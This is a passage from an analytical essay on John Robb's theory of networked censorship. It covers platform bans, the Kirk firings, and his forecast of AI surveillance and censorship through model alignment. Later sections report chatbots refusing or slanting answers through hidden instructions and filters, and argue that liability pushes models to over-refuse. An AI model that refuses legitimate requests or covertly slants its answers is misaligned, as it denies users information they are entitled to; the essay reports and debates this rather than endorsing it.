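In a 2022 essay for UnHerd, Park MacDougald separated Robb's account of online tribes from his warning about fascism. He valued the account as a reminder of how social media manipulates people's emotions, "whether or not one buys" the warning. He added that Robb also feared that a victory for the tribal right would bring disunion and nihilism. MacDougald advised readers to distrust official attempts to impose one interpretation of events and, equally, any theory that traces everything they dislike to a single plan. That last criticism applies only partly to Robb, who says that nobody directs the network but in 2021 described technology companies, Congress, street activists and Davos as all converging on the same result.

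One of MacDougald's readers, Kiat Huang, put more of the blame on institutions. He argued that companies, governments and newspapers had chosen to treat Twitter as a measure of public opinion, although 10% of its American users wrote 90% of the tweets. As a result, a small campaign could look like a mass movement. If Huang is right, an employer could escape much of the network's power by ignoring it.

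### Two remedies before the Senate

Robb presented his own remedy to a Senate antitrust subcommittee in September 2021. His written testimony, *Making Big Data Work for Us* (2021), argued that corporations in the internet economy farm people for their data as feudal lords farmed peasants, and that the solution is again to give people property. Users would move their data off the platforms into shared pools. Brokers with a legal duty to the users would license the data to companies that build AI and pay the users royalties.

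In the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Big Data, Big Questions* (2024), Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether Facebook should pay its American users $51.58 each, the advertising revenue it had reported per user in the United States and Canada for the previous quarter. Robb doubted they would get the full amount, but said people who owned their data could at least compare offers.

He also asked for digital rights. The law would specify what people may not say online, when a company may ban them, and when it may hide their posts without removing them. Companies would have to notify users quickly and give them a way to dispute the decision. Rutt had proposed a stricter version, in which the platform would have to quote the offending post and the rule it broke, and the user could stake money on an appeal to an independent arbitrator. A user who staked $1,000 and won would collect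 $10,000 from the platform.

Notice and appeal would help a banned user directly, but data ownership would not, since a company can pay someone royalties and still refuse to let them post. Robb's third proposal, a verified digital identity, could even make disconnection easier, because a system that links all of someone's accounts to one identity gives a hostile government or company a single place to cut that person off. Robb wanted people to keep the option of anonymity, but he told OODA Loop that he would accept an identity check drawing on a thousand signals, including location and photographs, if people could trust it.

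Charlotte Slaiman of Public Knowledge, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, asked the same senators for competition rules. In *Testimony of Charlotte Slaiman* (2021), she argued that Facebook could treat people badly because they couldn't leave a site where their friends, families and children's schools all were. When advertisers boycotted Facebook in 2020 for leaving hateful posts up, Mark Zuckerberg said they would be back "soon enough". Slaiman wanted the law to require interoperability, which would let people join a rival service and still communicate with friends on Facebook. She also asked for a right for users to take their data with them, limits on mergers, a privacy law and a specialist regulator.

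Slaiman's approach would reduce the harm a ban does to a user, and Robb's would make bans harder to impose. Interoperability between social networks would not have saved Parler, which had lost its hosting and been removed from the app stores, but Slaiman also backed a bill to restrain app stores. An appeal does little for a user when the platform has correctly applied a bad rule.

Senator Thom Tillis later asked Robb about Slaiman's proposed regulator. In his written reply (Tillis and Robb, *Questions for the Record*), Robb accepted the idea if the agency would establish the data brokers. He wrote that an agency focused on privacy rules and stricter content moderation would be "a disaster" because it would give China the lead in AI. The two witnesses therefore disagreed about whether a regulator should restrict the use of data or help people sell it.

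### Did the platforms punish one side?

Robb's account depends on the platforms having favoured the Blue Network. Twitter did suspend more of Trump's supporters. Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, describes a study that he and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They studied 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half of them for Trump and half for Biden. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

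The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Professional fact-checkers rated the sites. Because conservatives often distrust fact-checkers, the researchers also had politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate them, and the result was similar. A platform that punished misinformation without regard to party would therefore have suspended more Trump supporters. The libertarian magazine Reason said this cast doubt on JD Vance's view that the gap in suspensions came from political bias.

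The researchers say their results don't rule out bias. A difference in what the two groups shared also doesn't explain why Twitter suspended any particular account. Robb could also answer that the rule itself is biased, since a network that decides what counts as misinformation can apply its definition evenly and still silence its opponents. The balanced panels weaken that argument but don't refute it, because someone can agree that a website is unreliable without thinking that people should lose their accounts for linking to it.

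Later evidence comes from X, as Musk renamed Twitter. Its Community Notes system lets users write corrections to posts, and a correction appears only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that users had flagged 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones. They found no meaningful surplus of Republicans on X that could account for this. Because users do the flagging, a moderation team loyal to the Blue Network can't explain the gap.

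The evidence is stronger for Robb's view of how much power the platforms had. McCabe and colleagues, in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024), studied Twitter's removal of 70,000 accounts after the Capitol riot. They followed a panel of more than 500,000 active users and found that less misinformation circulated afterwards. One company's decision had changed what circulated across a national platform, but it is much less clear that such a decision can make a whole society think alike. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that content from the right-wing leaders' community, which included Trump's own account, fell sharply after the removals and then partly recovered.

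Researchers also disagree about what happens to the people a platform removes. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* cites earlier work in which removed users moved to less regulated sites and encountered more radical material there. If that is the usual result, deplatforming does harm by splitting the public into separate audiences rather than by creating a single orthodoxy.

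Robb's "network fascism" also requires the government as a partner. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued the Biden administration for pressing platforms to remove posts, many of them about Covid. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing, partly because they had not shown that officials' pressure, rather than the platforms' own judgment, caused the restrictions on their posts. The Court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. Trump signed an order against federal censorship on his first day back in office in January 2025.

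### Musk and the swarm against Russia

Robb believes that only a large outside shock could have stopped the process, and that Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 was that shock. He told Rutt that the restrictions were getting worse that year and that the companies could rewrite their terms of service whenever they liked. In his view, discontent could not build up because anyone who complained was considered evil by definition.

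Robb said the war in Ukraine prompted Musk to bid for Twitter. After Russia invaded in February 2022, companies of every size cut their ties with the country within weeks, and online groups expelled Russian members. Robb saw this as a dangerous swarm. He argued that the Blue Network, which already blamed Vladimir Putin for Trump's election, treated a regional war as a struggle against a new Hitler and dismissed the nuclear risk. In his view, nobody could stop the swarm, and it pushed Russia towards China. Robb said Musk had given this as his reason for the bid in interviews, though he did not name any. He also mentioned Musk's annoyance at the restrictions on his own posts.

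Rutt didn't recognise this description. He thought support for Ukraine came mainly from the internationalist elites of both parties, and that resisting a war of conquest was reasonable policy. Robb replied by blaming neoconservatives in Washington for years of NATO expansion, which is itself an explanation based on elites. His idea of a swarm helps explain the many small businesses and discussion groups that acted on their own. It explains less about government sanctions and weapons deliveries, and the link to Trump seems unnecessary, since many Europeans judged the invasion the same way without caring who had won the 2016 American election.

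Rutt also thought opinion had turned earlier. He said that by the summer of 2021 people across society felt the enforcers had gone too far, and that his own free speech campaign at MIT was part of that reaction. Robb agreed that discontent was growing but insisted that without Musk the networks would have crushed it. Rutt conceded that this was possible, and no evidence can settle it. But the right also had new media outside Twitter. Rutt put the audience for Rogan's 2024 interview with Trump at 57 million, compared with about 4.5 million for Fox News's best prime-time shows.

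The purchase also fits poorly with Robb's theory, because he had warned that the orthodoxy would be part of the infrastructure and very hard to escape, yet by his own account one buyer changed everything. That suggests the enforcement had depended heavily on who owned the platforms. Anyone who worries about concentrated power can take little comfort from this, since the next owner can change the rules again.

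Robb thinks the Red Network also solved its old problem of falling apart after a victory. Very large personal accounts, such as Musk's with more than 200 million followers, had replaced the anonymous crowd of 2016. Their owners tested ideas on their followers, adjusted to the response and could lead them to new positions. Robb says Musk's endorsement of Trump in the summer of 2024 removed the remaining stigma from supporting Trump. After the election, several of the account owners took government posts. In April 2025 Robb wrote that the Red Network had taken over the Republican Party and "neutralized the legacy media", and asked whether it could govern.

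### The firings after Charlie Kirk's death

A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at an event in Utah on 10 September 2025. Over the next two months, employers fired, suspended, investigated or disciplined more than 600 people for what they had said about him, according to Reuters' *The Charlie Kirk purge* (2025). Some of them had celebrated the killing. Lauren Vaughn, a kindergarten assistant in South Carolina, lost her job within days of quoting Kirk's remark that some gun deaths were "worth it" to preserve the Second Amendment and adding "Thoughts and prayers". At least a dozen of those who lost jobs or faced suspension had explicitly condemned the shooting.

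The method closely resembles the one Robb had described on the left. Users circulated screenshots with employers' names and phone numbers, and hundreds of angry messages followed. Chaya Raichik's account, Libs of TikTok, posted or shared the professional details of 37 people on the first night and at least 134 within a week. Another influencer, Scott Presler, asked for submissions and received more than 2,700 replies in a day. In at least five cases the crowd blamed someone for another person's words. Scores of people deleted their posts or locked their accounts.

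In 2019 Robb expected the right to become almost purely disruptive, with no competing morality to enforce. But the Kirk campaign had a moral standard, and people lost their jobs for violating it. In a *New York Times* essay, *The Right's Post-Kirk Crackdown Has a Familiar Mob Logic* (2025), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker compared the campaign to older mobs. He traced such events to "common knowledge", in which everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it, a mechanism that isn't specific to either party.

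Reuters cites two earlier waves for comparison. One advocacy group counted 22 academics dismissed in 2020, most of them for comments it said were deemed insensitive, and another counted more than 160 people fired over pro-Palestinian advocacy in 2024. The Kirk total isn't directly comparable, because it covers every occupation and includes investigations. It shows that the right can punish dissent on a large scale, but not that it does so several times as often as the left.

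The campaign also had far more direction than a swarm should. Vance told listeners to Kirk's podcast to "call their employer". Libs of TikTok tagged cabinet members in its posts, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to find employees who had criticised Kirk, according to SAN's *Hundreds in DOD investigated for Charlie Kirk posts*. Robb had described the owners of the big red accounts as challengers of official narratives, but here they were supplying names to officials.

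The case of Joshua Bregy, a climate scientist at Clemson University in South Carolina, shows how the crowd and the government worked together. He had shared a post saying that nobody should be gunned down but that Kirk was no martyr. A student Republican group called for his dismissal, and influencers and state legislators took up the demand. On 12 September Clemson promised to protect free speech. The next day Trump reposted a call to defund the university. Clemson fired Bregy on 16 September, after the leaders of the state legislature wrote to its trustees. This is closer to the alliance of network and government that Robb feared in 2021 than the Trump ban was, because in that case the companies acted against the head of the government.

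The punishments met some resistance, including from the right. Senator Ted Cruz objected when the federal broadcasting regulator pressed ABC to suspend the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, warning that conservatives would regret the precedent. Kirk's own organisation said that every American had the right to disagree with him respectfully. Public employees could also sue under the First Amendment, and by May 2026 the settlements came to at least $2 million, according to Axios' *$2 million and counting paid out in Charlie Kirk settlements* (2026). Michigan Public's *After losing jobs for posting about Charlie Kirk* (2026) reports that one former employee of Iowa's public defender received $125,000.

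The First Amendment doesn't bind private employers, a gap Robb had asked the Senate to fill for platforms. Kimberly Hunt, a human resources worker, lost her job at an Arizona construction firm over a video about Kirk. She started an online fundraiser that collected more than $88,000.

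## December 2025 to December 2026: the warning about AI alignment and automated surveillance

Robb returned to the Long Night in December 2025, three months after Kirk's death. The Red Network held the White House and Congress, and its supporters had just gotten large numbers of people fired, but Robb still worried more about the Blue Network. In *The Long Night Returns* (2025), he argued that Musk's purchase of Twitter had only delayed the Long Night, and that when the Blue Network regained power, it would have AI good enough to automate surveillance, which it had lacked in 2020.

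### Three stages

Robb calls the result a "surveillance-state-as-a-service", by analogy with software that customers rent instead of building. It would begin with censorship on every platform. AI would analyse all written and spoken conversations and all captured images and video, and would soon do this in real time for a whole population.

In the second stage, developers would train AI systems to hold orthodox views. Chatbots would discourage, disparage or block unauthorised conversations. Robb says that about a billion people already use AI as a friend, colleague, therapist or tutor, and that a tutor with orthodox views would shape a child's character.

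In the third stage, AI "minders" would follow each person online and offline. They would predict behaviour, score people on how dangerous they seemed and how far they strayed from approved norms, and punish infractions. Someone with a bad score might be judged unfit for a job, lose access to public services or get a visit from the police.

The free part of the essay ends as Robb begins a comparison with the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. The Stasi needed about 90,000 full-time staff, and many more informants, to watch some 16 million people, and AI would make most of that labour unnecessary.

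Robb had been less confident about the technology in October 2025, when he wrote that progress in AI was slowing and that companies could not build AI companions that stayed coherent for more than a few hours. By June 2026 he described models that could do about sixteen hours of work without supervision. The earlier limit may not have mattered much for surveillance, since a minder could be a database that many short analyses keep up to date.

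### A billion posts a day

The first stage is mostly sorting posts. To see the difficulty, suppose people publish a billion posts a day and 0.1% of them break the rules. Suppose also that a classifier, a program that sorts posts into allowed and forbidden, is right 99% of the time about both kinds.

The classifier catches 990,000 of the million forbidden posts. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999 million allowed posts, or 9.99 million. In total it flags about 11 million posts a day, of which only about 9% are real breaches.

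If the platform removes everything the classifier flags, it removes ten posts that broke no rule for every one that did. If the errors fell at random, someone who posted ten times a day and never broke a rule would get about 36 false flags a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those who write sarcastically or quote a forbidden opinion to condemn it. A minder that counted flags would mark those people as dissidents.

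Human reviewers could check the flags first. If each reviewer checked one a minute for eight hours a day, it would take about 23,000 people to check the 11 million flags from a day's billion posts. That is a quarter of the Stasi's full-time staff, so Robb is right that automation makes mass surveillance cheap. Even if the classifier were right 99.9% of the time, half the posts it flagged would be flagged wrongly.

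The result also depends on how much the rules forbid. If 10% of posts broke them, the original classifier would flag 108 million posts a day, and 92% of those flags would be correct. So the same tool is bad at finding something rare, such as a terrorist threat, but much better at sweeping censorship. A government that wants people to be afraid may not mind the false accusations, though a company that needs to keep its users probably would.

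Automated enforcement also raises a problem specific to Robb's theory, because someone has to decide what counts as a breach before anyone can train or instruct the classifier. A crowd can enforce a standard that nobody has written down, but software needs a policy or a set of labelled examples, and whoever supplies them has the central authority that a networked orthodoxy is supposed to lack.

### What Robb means by alignment

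The second stage goes back to Robb's 2019 interview on The Jim Rutt Show. He thought then that AI would be more useful for managing the connections between people than for imitating human intelligence. He called systems that do this "social AIs" and said that two and a half billion people were already interacting with Facebook's. He said the struggle over the goals of such systems would be "the biggest fight ever". The resistance was pressing for a consensus on values that developers would write into the systems, while the insurgency wanted no controls.

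In the same conversation, Robb praised a benign version from Bruce Sterling's short story "Maneki Neko". A network in the story tracks what its members need and sends strangers requests to help. It might have someone bring coffee to a person who has just lost a job, and members who give more receive more. The network has to profile and rank everyone to do this, as the minders do. Robb seems to object less to the profiling than to who controls the system and for what purpose.

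Researchers use the word "alignment" more broadly than Robb does. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, quote a definition of it as making AI systems behave "in line with human intentions and values". This definition includes a chatbot refusing to explain how to build a bomb. In Robb's essay the word nearly always means obedience to a network, whether it is applied to a chatbot or to a future owner of X who gives in to pressure. He also writes that an effort to align AIs "will emerge", although every major developer was already aligning its AIs, mostly for non-political reasons.

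Ball and Hackemann nevertheless support his main point, because the same methods work for either purpose. They describe three places where a developer can intervene:

- **Before training**, the developer can filter the data. This is expensive, but a model can't easily repeat what it never learned.
- **After the initial training**, the developer can reward some answers and penalise others, or give the model written principles to follow. This costs less, and determined users can sometimes get around it.
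- **While the model is running**, the developer can add hidden instructions or a filter that blocks answers. This is quick and cheap, but superficial.

China provides their clearest evidence. Its internet regulator reportedly makes companies test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists also watched one Chinese chatbot write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Censorship can also spread unintentionally. Studies have found that Western models censor their answers when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, probably because they were trained on text already censored in China.

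Ball and Hackemann identify governments and the companies that build the models as the two groups with the power to misuse alignment on a large scale. They do not include crowds, which can shame a professor directly but can change a chatbot only by persuading or frightening someone who controls it.

They want alignment research to continue, because badly aligned systems can also hurt people. They propose independent audits, better tests for suppressed information, and competition between models. Rutt also recommended competition in 2019, and Robb replied that challengers would struggle to get enough data. Ball and Hackemann think the American constitution would probably stop the government from ordering censorship, but might protect a private company that slants its own chatbot.

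### Who has used the tools so far

The best-known American case involves Musk, whom Robb credits with stopping the Long Night. Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders. Ball and Hackemann report that Grok's tone soon shifted, apparently because of changes to its hidden instructions. It also began promoting claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change. Grok praised Hitler after another edit added an instruction to be more "politically incorrect".

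This fits Robb's fear that someone could build one set of views into a system that millions of people consult. It doesn't fit his account of who would do it or how, because the owner made the change without a network first reaching a consensus. The edits were also clumsy and widely noticed, so Grok is a poor example of an orthodoxy that people can't see or escape, though a more careful owner might hide the changes better.

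The federal government has also used its position as a customer to influence AI models. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that required agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. The order applied only to federal purchases, so a company could ignore it and sell to everyone else. But Robb accuses the EU of using access to its market to influence AI alignment, and the order was a milder form of the same method.

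Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, came under harsher pressure. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), Trump and Hegseth designated the company a threat to the national security supply chain on 27 February 2026 and banned it, and any business that used its products, from government contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for certain autonomous weapons. Robb expected a Blue government to coerce Musk in 2029 by threatening his businesses, but here a Republican government threatened another company's business because it would not help with surveillance.

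The closest thing to a minder also appeared under Trump. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and to revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The plan combines the first stage's automated reading with the third stage's punishment. It also has the same problem as the worked example, because real supporters of Hamas are probably rare among foreign students and software can easily mistake criticism of Israel for support.

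Robb did give this kind of pressure some attention. In October 2025 he wrote that Israel had used its influence to suppress American opposition to the war in Gaza, including university protests, and his December essay lists "pro-Israel networks" among those who want tighter surveillance and censorship. But he treats them as secondary to the Blue Network. In the American cases so far, a Republican administration or a conservative owner has taken the lead. These cases support his warning about the tools better than his prediction about who would use them.

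In June 2026 Robb criticised the Trump administration for restricting who could use AI, a separate issue from which opinions AI allows. By his account, the government barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models because of the models' hacking abilities, and Anthropic responded by shutting off all access. The government later approved about 100 organisations to use the more powerful one. Robb thought the restrictions were less about security than about reserving the benefits of AI for existing elites.

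### Forecasts for 2026, 2028 and 2029

In April 2025 Robb described the Blue Network as "shattered" and suggested that it might revive if ChatGPT launched a social network. By December he expected divisions among Republicans to bring it back. His essay contains three dated forecasts.

Robb expected a harsh midterm election for the Republicans in 2026. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. Such a result fits his forecast but is only weak evidence for his theory, because the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, whether or not its online supporters have split.

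Robb expects another heavy Republican defeat in 2028, when the Red Network will no longer have Trump as its focal point. He now calls Trump himself the network's "plausible promise", so by his own account the network differs from the leaderless Iraqi insurgency.

Robb's third forecast is that in 2029 a Democratic government with a strong mandate will put regulatory pressure on X, Tesla and SpaceX. The aim would be to bring down the high share prices that Musk relies on to pay for growth, until he gives up control of X. He could keep using X's data to build Grok, and the Blue Network would bring X back into line. This forecast depends on the second, and both remain open. It is specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike the Long Night as a whole.

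Like his account of Musk's purchase, it gives great importance to the owner of one platform. Robb writes that Trump got around the news media in 2016 "entirely" because of Twitter.

### Britain and the fine on X

Robb says the Long Night is already advancing in the EU, in a cruder and more bureaucratic form. As his first piece of evidence, he says police in Britain, which left the EU in 2020, arrest 30 people a day under laws against offensive speech.

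The number is about right. The Times of London reported in April 2025 that police had made roughly 12,000 arrests in 2023, or 33 a day, under two laws on malicious communications. But those laws also cover threats and indecent messages, so the total includes many cases that have nothing to do with political dissent. Far fewer people were sentenced. British police often arrest people over what they send or post, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those people had challenged an orthodoxy.

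Robb went further in June 2026, when he called Britain a "networked tyranny". He argued that it had become a "hollow state", a country that has given up nationalism and so lost the shared loyalty that lets a government make coherent decisions. In his view, the government suppressed news of assaults by immigrants because it saw such news as a threat to its legitimacy, so the discussion moved to social networks and became nationalist. In this account a weak government is trying to silence a network of dissenters, whereas in his account of America a confident network captures institutions and punishes dissent.

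His second piece of evidence is the EU's fine on X in December 2025, which he gives as $140 million. The official figure was €120 million, about the same amount. The European Commission imposed the fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It cited the misleading design of X's paid blue check marks, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and a failure to give researchers proper access to public data, but no failure to remove posts.

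Robb thinks the EU fined X to open up its data, so that officials could prove statistically that X broke the EU's speech rules and then impose more fines. The complaint about researchers' access gives this some support, because better data would make it easier to measure what circulates on X. The other two grounds for the fine don't fit his explanation, and he is inferring the motive.

Type Investigations reported in an August 2026 investigation with MIT Technology Review that Vance had asked a State Department team to look for cases in which platforms had censored speech in Germany, France, Ireland and the UK. A former official said the team found fewer than ten removals from X, all connected to police investigations of violent extremism. Vance has denied ordering such a report. A count of removals from X leaves out arrests and people who decide not to post.

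### Is alignment censorship?

Few people have replied directly to Robb's December essay. Many of the same claims come up in the wider dispute over alignment and censorship, but the people in that dispute are generally responding to someone other than Robb.

In *Is the Left's Censorship Industrial Complex Pulling the Strings Behind AI?*, O'Neil (2026) accuses Anthropic of taking advice from activists who want to silence conservatives. Writing for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, he points to four organisations that Anthropic names as partners in its work on terrorist and violent extremist content. Two former employees of the Southern Poverty Law Center, which has put mainstream conservative groups on its "hate map", founded one of the four, the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism. The Global Project says it does not cover far-left extremism. Anthropic replied that it works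 with well-established, nonpartisan groups to prevent real-world violence.

O'Neil's argument is the closest of these to Robb's, because it describes a network of activists that influences an AI company from outside. It is fair to question the choice of an adviser that studies only one side. But O'Neil gives no example of Claude refusing or distorting a conservative opinion, so he shows that these groups have access to Anthropic but not how they have used it.

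Critics of Trump have made a similar argument about different victims. Wang and Göksel, in *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, imagine a chatbot that refuses to help a woman who urgently needs an abortion, or scolds a parent who asks about a gay child. They define censorship as any intentional suppression of content by states or corporations, and by that definition all alignment qualifies. They accept that some censorship is justified, but object that the word "alignment" makes censorship sound harmless and draws attention away from the companies and governments that decide what to suppress.

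The definition is so broad that it covers both refusing to help with a phishing email and refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, so it can't be used to determine which refusals are wrong. Ball and Hackemann offer a narrower test, in which misuse means violating internationally recognised human rights or serving a few powerful people at the expense of users. They admit that this still leaves hard cases, because countries disagree about the limits of free speech.

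Wang and Göksel explain why chatbots might become more restrictive than social media without any political campaign. American law mostly protects a platform from liability for what its users post, but a company may be liable for text its own model writes, so it has a legal reason to make the model refuse too much. Developers also train new models partly on text that older models wrote, which can pass on their restrictions. Ordinary caution could therefore produce the sameness that Robb fears, without a network enforcing it.

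Type Investigations challenges the broader belief that government agencies, researchers and technology companies worked together to silence conservatives. Its reporters found nearly 30,000 posts on X about a "censorship industry" or "censorship-industrial complex". Of the 13,475 accounts that posted or shared such material, 71% did so only once. One activist, Mike Benz, wrote more than 440 of the posts. The reporters conclude that a few people, with help from a close group of conservative organisations and media outlets, turned a fringe theory into government policy. The administration then used the theory to justify closing offices that tracked foreign propaganda.

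The number of people who promote a claim doesn't determine whether it is true, and the reporters acknowledge that platforms sometimes went too far. Their findings weaken Robb's argument less than Benz's, because Robb's enforcers don't need a plan or a secret agreement. But his December essay is harder to separate from the theories the reporters criticise. In it he writes that regaining control of information will be the Blue Network's "top priority", and he describes a campaign against Musk, with a start date and a financial strategy, that only an organisation with leaders could carry out.
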